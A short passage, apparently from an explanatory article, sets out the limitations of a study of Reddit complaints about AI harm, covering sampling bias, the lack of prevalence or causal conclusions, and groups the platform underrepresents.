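The sample is also unrepresentative. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of posts about AI harm. The results can't show what share of AI users suffer a given harm, and a rise in complaints may simply mean that more people are using AI. They also don't establish cause, because nobody checked the users' explanations of what happened. Groups that Reddit underrepresents, including older people and people who don't write in English, may have different complaints.
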